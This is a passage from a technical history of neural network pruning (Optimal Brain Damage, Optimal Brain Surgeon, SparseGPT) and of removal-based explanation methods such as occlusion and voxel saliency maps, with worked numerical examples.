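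Skeletonization repeats three steps: train the network, estimate the relevance of each unit, and remove the least relevant one. The user decides in advance when to stop. In one test, a network was trained to tell eastbound from westbound trains in drawings using seven input features. Six of the features were partly correlated with the answer, and either of two pairs was enough to determine it. Since seven features make 21 pairs, removing five inputs at random would leave a sufficient pair 9.5% of the time. Skeletonization succeeded in all 100 runs, while other procedures tested succeeded in 50% to 90%.

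The method also helped with training. In one task, the network had to pass on one of four input signals, selected by two other inputs. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn the task in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and shrank to four never failed and needed slightly less training in total. On ten sets of random input-output pairs, the failure rate fell from 17% to 8.3% on average, though it rose from 38% to 55% in one set.

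Mozer and Smolensky had expected a network with spare hidden units to spread its solution over all of them. They were surprised that removing one often left performance acceptable, even without further training.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Mozer and Smolensky suggested putting gates on individual connections too, and noted that Yann LeCun (then spelled Le Cun) had independently developed a very similar procedure that did this. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990), published a year later, uses second derivatives instead and assumes that the first derivatives vanish after training.

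The derivation starts with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in the error, δE, when each weight w_i changes by δw_i:

δE = Σ_i g_i δw_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii δw_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δw_i δw_j + higher-order terms

Here g_i is the first derivative of the error with respect to w_i. The second derivatives h_ij form the Hessian matrix. Its diagonal entry h_ii is the curvature of the error along w_i, which measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the minimum.

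At a minimum every g_i is zero, so the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the sum over pairs of weights, which amounts to assuming that deleting several weights raises the error by the total of their separate effects. They had little choice, since the Hessian of their network of about 2,600 parameters had some 6.5 million entries. Finally, they assumed that the error is nearly quadratic and ignored the higher-order terms. Deleting weight k means changing it by −w_k, which leaves

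s_k = h_kk w_k² / 2

They called this the weight's saliency. It is an estimated increase in error, unlike the saliency in a gradient map, which is a derivative of the output. The curvatures come from a backward pass that is much like ordinary backpropagation and takes a similar amount of computation.

Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 100, and another is 1 with a curvature of 0.2. The small weight's score is ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the large one's is ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. Pruning by size would remove the small weight, even though removing it would increase the error five times as much as removing the large one.

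Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on their own network for reading handwritten digits, which they described as state of the art. It had 2,578 adjustable parameters controlling about 100,000 connections. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters first. Deleting parameters at random raised the error too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted error matched the actual error for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the terms left out of the prediction mattered too much. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on either the training examples or new ones.

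They also used the scores interactively. When they charted the saliencies in an earlier network of 10,000 parameters, they were surprised to find that whole groups of parameters were expendable, and they cut out the second-to-last layer. This halved the number of parameters. The squared error on new digits rose by 50%, but the network misclassified slightly fewer of them. This is a modest kind of interpretability, because a person looking at the charts learned something about the network that led to a better design.

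### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to dropping the terms for pairs of weights. In every problem they examined, many of those terms were as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole Hessian H and allows the remaining weights to change. For each weight w_q, it finds the change in all the weights that sets w_q to zero and increases ½ δwᵀHδw the least. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard technique for minimizing under a constraint, gives

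δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q and L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

The vector e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹e_q is column q of the inverse Hessian. L_q is the estimated increase in error after the other weights have adjusted. If H is diagonal, L_q equals the Optimal Brain Damage score and the other weights do not change.

In an invented network with three weights, all equal to 1, weights 1 and 2 have nearly the same effect. Their cross term h₁₂ is 0.9, and the other cross terms are zero.

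| Weight | Curvature | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Optimal Brain Damage removes weight 3. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes weight 1 (or, equally well, weight 2) and raises its partner from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the loss. Romero and Sopena advise retraining without each candidate input before choosing one to remove, also because the remaining weights can compensate for a removal. Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula approximates the effect of that retraining without doing any.

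The Hessian is hard to invert because it is very large. Hassibi and Stork approximated it by a sum of products of gradients, one for each training example, leaving out a term that is small when the outputs are close to their targets. This let them update the inverse directly with each example and finish after one pass through the data. Time and storage still grow with the square of the number of weights.

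They tried all three methods on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive or, where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Across different trained versions of the network, only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a dispensable weight every time. In the case they illustrated, the other methods removed weights the network needed, and no amount of retraining could repair the damage. On the MONK's problems, three public tests for learning programs, their pruned networks matched the accuracy of another group's networks while cutting the number of weights from 58 to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4.

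Their largest example was NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English text. They contrasted their final 1,560 weights with the 18,000 in the original 1987 network, a nearly twelvefold difference. But pruning accounts for a reduction of only about 3.6 times, because they started from a network of 5,546 weights. The error on new text fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

A follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993), reported that the retraining that Optimal Brain Damage requires may make a network worse on new examples, because it can reintroduce noise from the training data. Hassibi and colleagues ran these comparisons on their own method, mostly with small networks, but their objection to the diagonal approximation agrees with what Le Cun and colleagues saw after 800 deletions.

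### Pruning by size returns

Hassibi and Stork called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to rescue a network after many wrong deletions. But in 2015 the simplest criterion, the size of the weight, became the standard one. Han, Tran and colleagues wanted image networks to run on phones, where fetching a weight from memory uses far more energy than multiplying by it. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), they trained a network, deleted every weight whose size was below a threshold and retrained the rest, then repeated the deletion and retraining several times.

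Pruning with retraining reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and VGG-16, a larger image network, from 138 million to 10.3 million. Without retraining, AlexNet began to lose accuracy after about half its weights were removed. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

Han and colleagues cited both second-order methods but rejected them because second derivatives take extra computation, and did not test them on the same networks. Their result shows that large networks have so many spare weights that a crude criterion works very well with enough retraining. A better criterion might still have removed more weights.

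### Gates on deep networks

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, removed whole feature maps, each the grid of activations that a filter produces as it moves across an image. They put a gate on each map and estimated the effect of closing it from the first-order Taylor term, the activation h times the derivative of the error with respect to h. They described the core idea as the same as in Optimal Brain Damage, but explained that Le Cun and colleagues ignored this term because it averages to zero over the examples in a trained network. Since the term is positive for some examples and negative for others, they took its absolute value for each example before averaging, so that the values didn't cancel. Absolute derivatives showed the relevance of rainfall in the crop network in the same way.

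The derivative of the error with respect to a map's gate is the sum of h ∂E/∂h over the positions in the map. For a single example, the 2016 criterion is therefore the absolute value of the derivative Mozer and Smolensky used, divided by the number of positions. Both groups faced the problem that the first derivative fades as training succeeds. Mozer and Smolensky changed the error function, while Molchanov and colleagues changed the order of averaging and taking absolute values. Molchanov and colleagues did not cite the 1989 paper, but they cited a 1993 survey of pruning and mentioned another group that had independently found a similar measure in 2016. They probably reinvented the measure independently, since anyone who expands the error around a gate will arrive at this product.

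Faster computers let Molchanov and colleagues test the gate criterion, a first-order estimate of how much removing a unit changes the error, on a scale that was impractical in 1989. They removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in a version of VGG-16 trained to recognize bird species, one at a time, and recorded the change in error. This measurement matches Mozer and Smolensky's original definition of relevance, except that Molchanov and colleagues ignored the sign because ranking by absolute change gave better pruning. Within layers, the average rank correlation with these measurements was 0.73 for the gate criterion, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for weight size. But on AlexNet with the full ImageNet data, Optimal Brain Damage did best across layers, at 0.72 compared with 0.55 for the gate criterion. The gate criterion's practical advantage was probably that it was faster to compute.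 The second-order scores took 30 times as long in their implementation, although they acknowledged that a better one might take only 50% longer.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, moved the gates to individual connections and computed the derivatives before training, which shrinks them. The score for a connection with weight w is the absolute value of w ∂E/∂w, computed from one small batch of examples. They removed the lowest-scoring connections and then trained the network once. It reached virtually the same accuracy as the unpruned network on several image tasks.

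They cited Mozer and Smolensky but insisted that their own criterion was different. The older method is meant to find the units whose removal harms performance least, so it uses the signed derivative and needs a trained network, whereas theirs measures influence in either direction. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, instead credited Mozer and Smolensky with introducing the criterion. Both views are defensible. The gate, the point at which to differentiate and the suggestion to treat connections the same way were all in print by 1989, but discarding the sign and pruning an untrained network were new. Of these two changes, only pruning an untrained network changed what pruning could do.

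### Second-order methods for language models

Retraining a model with 175 billion weights is very expensive, which again strengthened the case for adjusting the remaining weights by formula. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) applied the Optimal Brain Surgeon update to large language models one layer at a time. They minimized the squared change in a layer's output on a sample of text, rather than the error of the whole model. This measure is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the 1993 formula is exact for a single deletion. The Hessian depends only on the layer's inputs, so every row of the weight matrix starts with the same one.

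After the first deletions, each row has lost different weights, so in principle each needs its own inverse. Frantar and Alistarh avoided this by processing the columns of the matrix from left to right and adjusting only the weights they had not yet reached, which lets all the rows share one sequence of inverses. The adjustments are somewhat less effective, but the computation for a layer falls by a factor roughly equal to its width.

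The method removed 50% to 60% of the weights of a 175-billion-weight model with little loss of accuracy, in under four and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Pruning the same model by weight size preserved accuracy only until about 10% of the weights were removed, and failed completely beyond 30%. With no retraining to make up for poor choices, the results confirmed Hassibi and Stork's complaint about pruning by size.

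Work on this approach continues. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT removes weights. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) breaks each weight matrix into simpler parts, called singular components, then uses the surgeon's expansion to remove some of them and correct the others. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) adapts the layer-by-layer version to networks whose units feed back into one another.

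### A line that kept its citations

Pruning researchers, unlike most developers of gradient saliency maps, still cite the work of the early 1990s. The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) traces most second-order methods for removing filters and channels to Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. *ALPS* (2024) and *MOONSHOT* (2026), which present methods for pruning large models, cite both papers, and *MOONSHOT* also cites a 1989 paper by Hanson and Pratt on making weights decay during training. *OPTIMA* (2025) and *GradMAP* (2026), which removes whole layers, cite Optimal Brain Damage. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) discusses Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon as forerunners of current scores.

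Han and colleagues cited the second-order methods although they chose not to use them. This is better evidence that later researchers knew the early work than citations by people who used a formula from 1993, since they would be expected to cite its source. Skeletonization was cited less consistently, as four of the later papers show.

| Later paper | Cites skeletonization | Cites Optimal Brain Damage | Cites Optimal Brain Surgeon |
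|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hamblin and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No | No |

This continuity probably exists partly because the goal stayed the same. Engineers in 1990 and in 2026 both wanted a smaller network with the same accuracy, so the old methods remained baselines to beat. The methods' names probably helped too, and later papers reused "Surgeon" in titles such as *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* and *The LLM Surgeon*. LeCun's prominence after 2012 may also have kept the 1990 paper well known, although it did not do the same for every early method.

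### Shrinking a network and explaining it

The early pruning papers treated a smaller network as easier to understand. Mozer and Smolensky argued that a simple network that is right in 95% of cases may be preferable to a complex one that is always right, if the aim is to describe its behaviour in a few rules. Hassibi and Stork suggested that their pruned networks were simple enough for others to extract the logical rules behind the data. After 2015, easier understanding became a side benefit of pruning. Han and colleagues remarked that in a digit-reading network, most of the surviving first-layer weights came from the middle of the image, where people write the digits.

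A score that is good for shrinking a network can mislead someone who wants to explain it. In the three-weight example, removing either weight 1 or weight 2 raises the error by only 0.095, because the other compensates for it. Removing both raises the error by 1.9. An engineer pruning the network recomputes the scores after each deletion, and so doesn't remove the second weight by mistake. A reader who treats the original scores as an explanation would conclude that neither weight matters much, even though together they matter more than the third.

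Retraining a pruned network is useful in engineering but causes a problem for analysis, because the retrained network may work differently from the original, and its structure is then weak evidence about the original. Scores computed with the weights fixed avoid this problem. *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) used such scores, modelled on Optimal Brain Damage, to explain networks trained on brain scans.

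Hamblin and colleagues said they pruned to extract interpretable circuits, not to save resources, and they ruled out any adjustment of the remaining weights. Their pruning scores used the response of one chosen filter instead of the network's error, so a connection counted as important if that filter depended on it, whether or not it helped the network classify images. For one filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, they reduced 12,864 kernels (the small grids of weights that connect one feature map to another) to 13. The filter's responses to 2,000 images remained highly correlated with the originals, and the subnetwork was small enough to draw in a single diagram.

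## Removing part of the input: variable deletion and occlusion

A trained network needs a number for every input, so an analyst can remove an input only by replacing its value with another. Mozer and Smolensky removed inputs the same way they removed hidden units, by setting the activation to zero. This works well for a feature that is either present or absent, but a body temperature of zero is an extreme reading rather than a missing one. Researchers in both periods had to choose a replacement value, and their scores depended on the choice.

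### Replacing a financial ratio with its average

Rating agencies grade companies' bonds by the risk of default, but outsiders do not know exactly how they set the grades. Utans and Moody (1991), in *Selecting neural network architectures via the prediction risk*, used neural networks to predict them. *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks* (Moody and Utans, 1992) describes the procedure. They had ten financial ratios for each of 196 firms and a scale of grades from 2 (CCC and below) to 19 (AAA).

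After comparing networks with 2 to 11 hidden units, they chose one with three. They then gave each ratio a score:

S_i = E(ratio i replaced by its average) − E(original data)

Here E is the average squared error on the training set, and the weights stay fixed. Every firm gets the same value for ratio i, so the ratio can no longer distinguish between firms. The score is a rise in error, like the relevance of a hidden unit in skeletonization. Measuring it directly for all ten inputs took only ten extra runs through the data, so there was no need to estimate it.

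They deleted ratios in order, lowest score first, and estimated each smaller network's error on new firms by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the firms, testing on the rest and repeating this for each fifth. The estimated error was lowest after they deleted two ratios. Separately, they used Optimal Brain Damage to prune nine individual weights. Five of these were among the six weights that connected the two deleted ratios to the hidden units. Nine weights picked at random from the network's 37 would include one or two of those six on average, so two quite different scores gave largely the same result about which ratios the network could do without.

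The two kinds of pruning together reduced the cross-validation error from 1.807 to 1.697 steps on the scale of grades, while the training error rose slightly, as one would expect if the deleted parts had mostly fitted noise. The 6% improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Moody and Utans used the same 196 firms to choose the network and to measure its error. They did not name the two discarded ratios, so they apparently valued the ranking as a step toward better forecasts rather than as a finding about bonds. In *Selection for Neural Networks*, a later study of the US business cycle, Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) gave the same practical reason for choosing inputs, that irrelevant ones can make forecasts worse.

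Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, explained why setting an input to zero is not enough. Each hidden unit's bias adjusts during training to the usual size of the inputs, so an arbitrary zero shifts the unit's total as well as removing information. In the bond data, where every ratio ran from 0 to 1, a zero would presumably have meant the lowest ratio in the sample. If an input's average is zero, replacing it with zero is the same as replacing it with its average.

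Moody also acknowledged that the score ignores correlations between inputs, so two ratios that carry similar information may both look unimportant. The suggested remedy was to convert the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and score those, but a score for a mixture of ten ratios is harder to interpret than a score for one ratio.

### Why deletion and derivatives disagree

For networks with many inputs, Moody proposed a faster estimate that multiplies the derivative of the error with respect to the input by the distance from the input's actual value to its average. This works if the network is close to linear over that distance, but can fail badly if it isn't.

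An example is y = tanh(3x₁ + x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped curve like the logistic function but runs from −1 to 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, 3x₁ + x₂ is 3.5 and the output is 0.998. The derivative is 3(1 − y²) = 0.011 for x₁ and 1 − y² = 0.004 for x₂. From these values, an analyst might conclude that neither input matters much. The table shows what happens if the analyst replaces one input and keeps the other.

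| Replacement | Output | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | – |
| x₁ set to 0 | 0.462 | 0.536 |
| x₁ set to 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| x₂ set to 0 | 0.995 | 0.003 |

Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output about 170 times as much as setting x₂ to zero, although its derivative is only three times as large. The curve is nearly flat at a total of 3.5, so small changes have almost no effect on the output, but removing x₁ lowers the total to 0.5, where the curve is steep.

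Deleting a variable can also have no effect when its derivative is nonzero. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2.36, but setting x₁ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Unlike a derivative, deletion measures how the output differs between the variable's actual value and its replacement.

Moody's shortcut is even less accurate in this example because it uses the error. If the desired output is 1, setting x₁ to zero raises the squared error by 0.289, but Moody's estimate is 0.00004. The cause is again the vanishing derivative that led Mozer and Smolensky to use a linear error.

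The table also shows how much the drop depends on the replacement value. If x₁ averages 0.8, replacing it with its average, as Moody and Utans did, gives a drop of 0.004, while replacing it with zero gives 0.536. Both numbers are correct, because the first compares this case with one where x₁ is average and the second compares it with one where x₁ is zero.

### One patient or one prediction at a time

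In *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction* (1993), Baxt studied a network that used 20 clinical variables to diagnose heart attacks in patients with chest pain. Baxt altered single variables in 706 patient records and recorded how much the output changed. For 8 of the 20 variables, the effects fell into two clusters, so the same finding could matter a great deal for one patient and little for another. Baxt's analysis is another exception to the remark by Baehrens and colleagues that neural network researchers had only scored inputs over whole datasets.

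In a follow-up, Baxt (1994) traced the two clusters to the values of the other variables. Some of the relationships the network seemed to use conflicted with what doctors learn about heart attacks. Such a conflict could be a discovery or an oddity of the data, and changing inputs cannot show which, because it reveals only what the network does.

The two clusters may also be partly due to the network's S-shaped output, which can make the effect of removing one symptom depend on another even if the network has learned no special relationship between them. In the tanh example, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.536 if x₂ is 0.5, but by only 0.005 if x₂ is 3, because x₂ alone is then enough to keep the output near 1. Still, Baxt found that a linear network made 21 errors on 350 test cases and the nonlinear one only 9, so the nonlinear network had learned something useful that the linear one could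 not.

In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions of any classifier by replacing a variable with each value it can take. Their method weights the resulting predictions by how common each value is and subtracts the weighted average from the original prediction. Suppose x₁ in the tanh example is 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The average output is then (0.462 + 0.998)/2 = 0.730, so x₁ scores 0.998 − 0.730 = 0.268. Replacing x₁ with its average value, 0.5, which no real case has, would give an output of 0.964 and a score of only 0.034. Like occlusion, the method explains one case by the change in the output, but it still removes one named variable at a time.

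### A grey square on a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image network finds the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They used a network much like AlexNet and covered part of the photograph with a grey square. They ran the covered image through the network, moved the square and repeated this until it had been everywhere. At each position they recorded three things:

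- the probability of the correct class
- the most probable class
- the total activation of one feature map in the top convolutional layer, the map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

Each set of results makes a map with one value per position of the square. They published the maps for three photographs.

| Correct class | What the strongest feature map responded to | Where covering the image lowered the class probability most |
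|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |

For most positions of the square, the network still labelled the first photograph "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but left a ball visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". The other two photographs show that the classification does not necessarily depend most on the most active feature map, since the classifier uses many maps. Zeiler and Fergus also used the test to check their deconvolutional displays, pictures of what a feature map responds to. The map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in its display.

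Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and does not just use broad scene context. For these three photographs, the maps show that the network uses the object, but they are weaker evidence that the background doesn't matter. If a dog is standing on grass, the square hides only some of the grass at any position, so a network that used grass as a clue would still have plenty of it. One of the feature maps in their network responded to grass in the background.

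Zeiler and Fergus also used covering in an experiment that appears in the 2013 version of the paper but not in the 2014 conference version. They covered the same part of each face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs facing the camera, and noted which activations in a layer rose and which fell. They then measured how often the direction of change differed between photographs. In the fifth layer, the figure was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for randomly placed patches. They took the lower figures as a sign that the network matches up corresponding parts of different dogs.

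Position may explain some of the difference. Activations in the fifth layer correspond to particular places in the image, and the left eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places, while random patches are not. In the seventh layer, where activations no longer correspond to particular places, the figures were almost equal (0.068 to 0.069, compared with 0.073). Zeiler and Fergus suggested instead that the upper layers might be distinguishing between breeds.

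### What the square added

Zeiler and Fergus called their test a sensitivity analysis, as Moody and Utans had called theirs. The two tests are more similar than they appear, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every photograph before it entered the network. The average ImageNet photograph is a nearly uniform grey, so a grey square of about that shade reaches the network as a block of zeros. In that case, Moody's two replacements are the same. Zeiler and Fergus did not explain why they chose grey.

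*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 such methods by how they remove inputs, what model behaviour they measure and how they summarize each input's influence.

| Method | Part removed | Replacement | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody and Utans | One financial ratio | Its average | Rise in error over the training set |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko | One variable | All its values, weighted by frequency | Change in one prediction |
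| Zeiler and Fergus | A square of neighbouring pixels | Grey | Class probability, top class and activation of one feature map, for one image |

The main addition was to remove neighbouring inputs together. Replacing one pixel of a photograph with its average barely changes the output, since the pixels around it carry nearly the same information. Moody had pointed out this problem with correlated inputs. Covering a square of the image partly solves it by removing a group of correlated inputs at once, and the result still refers to something a viewer can see. Measuring the activation of an internal feature map as well as the output was also a useful extension.

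The experimenter must then choose the size of the square. A very small square has little effect because it leaves most of an eye or a wheel visible, while a very large one produces a blurred map because it covers the object and its surroundings together. Zeiler and Fergus did not report the size of their square or how far they moved it each time.

Covering one square of an image at a time cannot show that either of two distant regions would be enough to keep the output high. Suppose y = tanh(3x₁ + 3x₂), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the two visible wheels of a car and both equal 1. Covering either wheel lowers the output by 0.005, but covering both lowers it from almost 1 to 0. Many of the methods that Covert and colleagues reviewed address this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over all the combinations of other inputs that could be present. Ten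 financial ratios have 1,024 combinations. An image divided into 49 patches has about 560 trillion, so researchers have to estimate the average from a sample.

Occlusion takes a lot of computation, even when it covers one square at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 × 25 = 625 positions, each of which needs a forward pass. Moving it one pixel at a time would take 37,249 forward passes. A gradient saliency map needs one forward and one backward pass. But occlusion needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

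A shorter paper on the same framework, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), calls it remarkable that so many researchers arrived at removal "with some degree of independence". It suggests that removal may be a natural way for people to explain complex decisions. If so, the similarity between the bond-rating score and the grey square is weak evidence that one led to the other.

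### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Setting one of a firm's ratios to the average still describes a plausible firm, but few photographs contain a plain grey square. The output may therefore change because information is missing or because the altered image is unusual. The unusual appearance alone cannot explain the Pomeranian result, because the same square had much less effect elsewhere in the photograph. The problem is worse for methods that cover many regions at once.

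Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An analyst who scored regions by removal would have concluded that the blacked-out parts were evidence of a tumour. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measured it by comparing how often a network predicts each class for altered and unaltered inputs. The measure is imperfect because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the tumour itself is hidden, but the shift persisted even when they avoided covering the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

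Other researchers had tried filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the network on partly covered inputs, or changing its design. Sridhar and colleagues left the network unchanged and added a linear correction to its class scores, fitted so that the prediction for a partly covered input agrees with the prediction for the full one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. However, the resulting explanations describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the original.

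A better replacement value helps only up to a point. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites comparisons in which zeros gave poor results and averages from the same kind of data did better. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an average can be highly atypical, as a uniform grey image is among photographs. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over values that are plausible given the rest of the input, and show that only this approach is consistent with the standard rules of probability. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead weight each value by how common it is overall, so their method can combine an age of ten with a retirement pension. Applying Covert and colleagues' approach to photographs requires another model to generate plausible content for the gap.

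*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes removal tests on medical images that gave different results depending on which of several replacements was used. One replacement was the average of the healthy training images at each pixel, which might seem natural in medicine because it replaces diseased tissue with healthy tissue. The researchers found no clear criterion for choosing a replacement.

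Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, showed that the difficulty arises even in a linear model, y = w·x + b. Replacing input i with zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, the input's contribution. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to the input raises the output by w_i/2 on average, which depends only on the derivative. Suppose one input has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 1. The second input looks five times as important as the first when inputs are replaced with zero, but half as important when noise is added. When analysts judge importance scores by removing the top-ranked inputs, occlusion therefore does better if they use zeros, and gradient saliency does better if they use noise.

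For a deep image network, Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements both removed information and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image consisted entirely of replacement values. They proposed computing a replacement image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer close to zero. This removed information better and kept the images more realistic, but different networks then get different replacements, so a difference between their scores may come partly from the replacements.

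## A saliency map for brain scans in 1995

Mørch and colleagues also scored inputs by removing them, but their networks had tens of thousands of inputs, each a voxel in a brain scan. They displayed the scores as a three-dimensional picture and called it a saliency map, 18 years before Simonyan and colleagues gave the same name to images made from derivatives. The group, from Denmark and Minnesota, wanted the map to help people interpret a trained network and explain it to its users, who in this case were neuroscientists. Hansen and Rieger recall that neuroscientists at the time relied mostly on statistical parametric mapping, which tests each voxel for a response to a task, and that neural network researchers very much wanted to produce matching maps.

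### More voxels than scans

Positron emission tomography (PET) measures brain activity indirectly and produces a three-dimensional image. Each scan had 128 × 128 × 48 voxels, or 786,432 in total. The paper gives the total as 768,432, probably because two digits were swapped. In one of the two datasets, the researchers masked out all but 34,863 voxels.

They had only 64 scans in each dataset. A network with three hidden units would need 104,589 weights to connect them to 34,863 voxels, and a great many settings of those weights would fit 64 scans equally well. To avoid this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the scans vary most. Once the average scan is subtracted, 64 scans can vary in at most 63 independent directions, so 63 numbers describe each training scan exactly. The three hidden units then need only 189 weights. The network is

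y = Σ_a W_a tanh(Σ_k w_ak v_k), with v_k = Σ_i b_ki x_i

Here x_i is the value of voxel i minus its average over the scans, and b_ki is that voxel's weight in component k. The weight w_ak connects component k to hidden unit a, and W_a connects that unit to the output. Since every component is a weighted sum of voxels, the output is still a function of the voxels, and an analyst can remove any voxel or differentiate the output with respect to it.

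### Removing one voxel

Mørch and colleagues defined the saliency of voxel i as

S_i = E(voxel i removed, network retrained) − E(all voxels)

E is the average squared error on the training scans. They would have preferred to use the error on new scans, but expected any estimate of it from so little data to be inaccurate. To remove a voxel, they set its share in every component to zero. This replaces the voxel's value with its average, as Utans and Moody did with a financial ratio.

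The definition requires retraining the network once for each of the 34,863 voxels. The researchers argued that retraining would make little difference, because activity in different voxels is highly correlated and removing one should barely change the best weights. So they kept the weights fixed, as in Optimal Brain Damage, the paper they cited for the word "saliency". Measuring the error directly would still take about 2.2 million forward passes (34,863 voxels times 64 scans), so they estimated it from derivatives.

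### Voxel value times derivative

To derive the estimate, suppose that an analyst multiplies voxel i by a number α in every scan. By the chain rule, at α = 1 the error changes with α at the rate Σ_n x_ni ∂E/∂x_ni, where x_ni is the voxel's value in scan n. Removing the voxel takes α from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate of its saliency is

S_i ≈ −Σ_n x_ni ∂E/∂x_ni

Mørch and colleagues expanded the error around the entries b_ki instead, but shrinking those entries has the same effect on the network as shrinking the voxel. If d_n is the desired output for scan n and N is the number of scans, the derivative of the squared error turns the estimate into

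S_i ≈ (2/N) Σ_n (d_n − y_n) × x_ni ∂y_n/∂x_ni

The product x_ni ∂y_n/∂x_ni is now known as gradient times input. Deep learning researchers adopted it in the later 2010s to estimate how much each input contributes to an output. The 1995 estimate multiplies this product by the network's remaining error on each scan, then adds up the results. A scan with no error adds nothing, and a scan for which the output is too high counts with the opposite sign from one for which it is too low.

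The researchers also derived a second-order term, but their version leaves out interactions between the components. With the usual approximation for squared errors, the complete term is the average of (x_ni ∂y_n/∂x_ni)² over the scans.

In an invented example with one scan and two voxels, the network is y = 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂. The voxel values are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, so the output is 0.5. The desired output is 0.9, so the squared error is 0.16. The table uses the complete second-order term.

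| Voxel | Gradient times input | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Actual change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Voxel 2 has a negative score because removing it brings the output closer to the target.

The first-order estimate is Mozer and Smolensky's gate estimate applied to voxels instead of hidden units, and it has the same weakness. If training uses all the components and reaches a minimum of the error, the estimate is zero for every voxel. Mørch and colleagues noted that pruning changes this, because the error need not be at a minimum with respect to the deleted weights. Some estimates are then negative, and the researchers treated these as zero. The first-order map therefore depends partly on how the analyst pruned the network and when training stopped, not only on what the network learned.

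### Eye movements and finger movements

In the first experiment, eight people each had eight scans while moving their eyes at different rates, and the network predicted the rate from the scan. Mørch's 1998 doctoral thesis, *A Multivariate Approach to Functional Neuro Modeling*, describes the task for what appears to be the same dataset. When a light came on at one side, the subjects had to look at the mirror-image position on the other side instead of at the light. Each subject did this at six different rates, one per scan, and looked at a fixed light in the other two scans.

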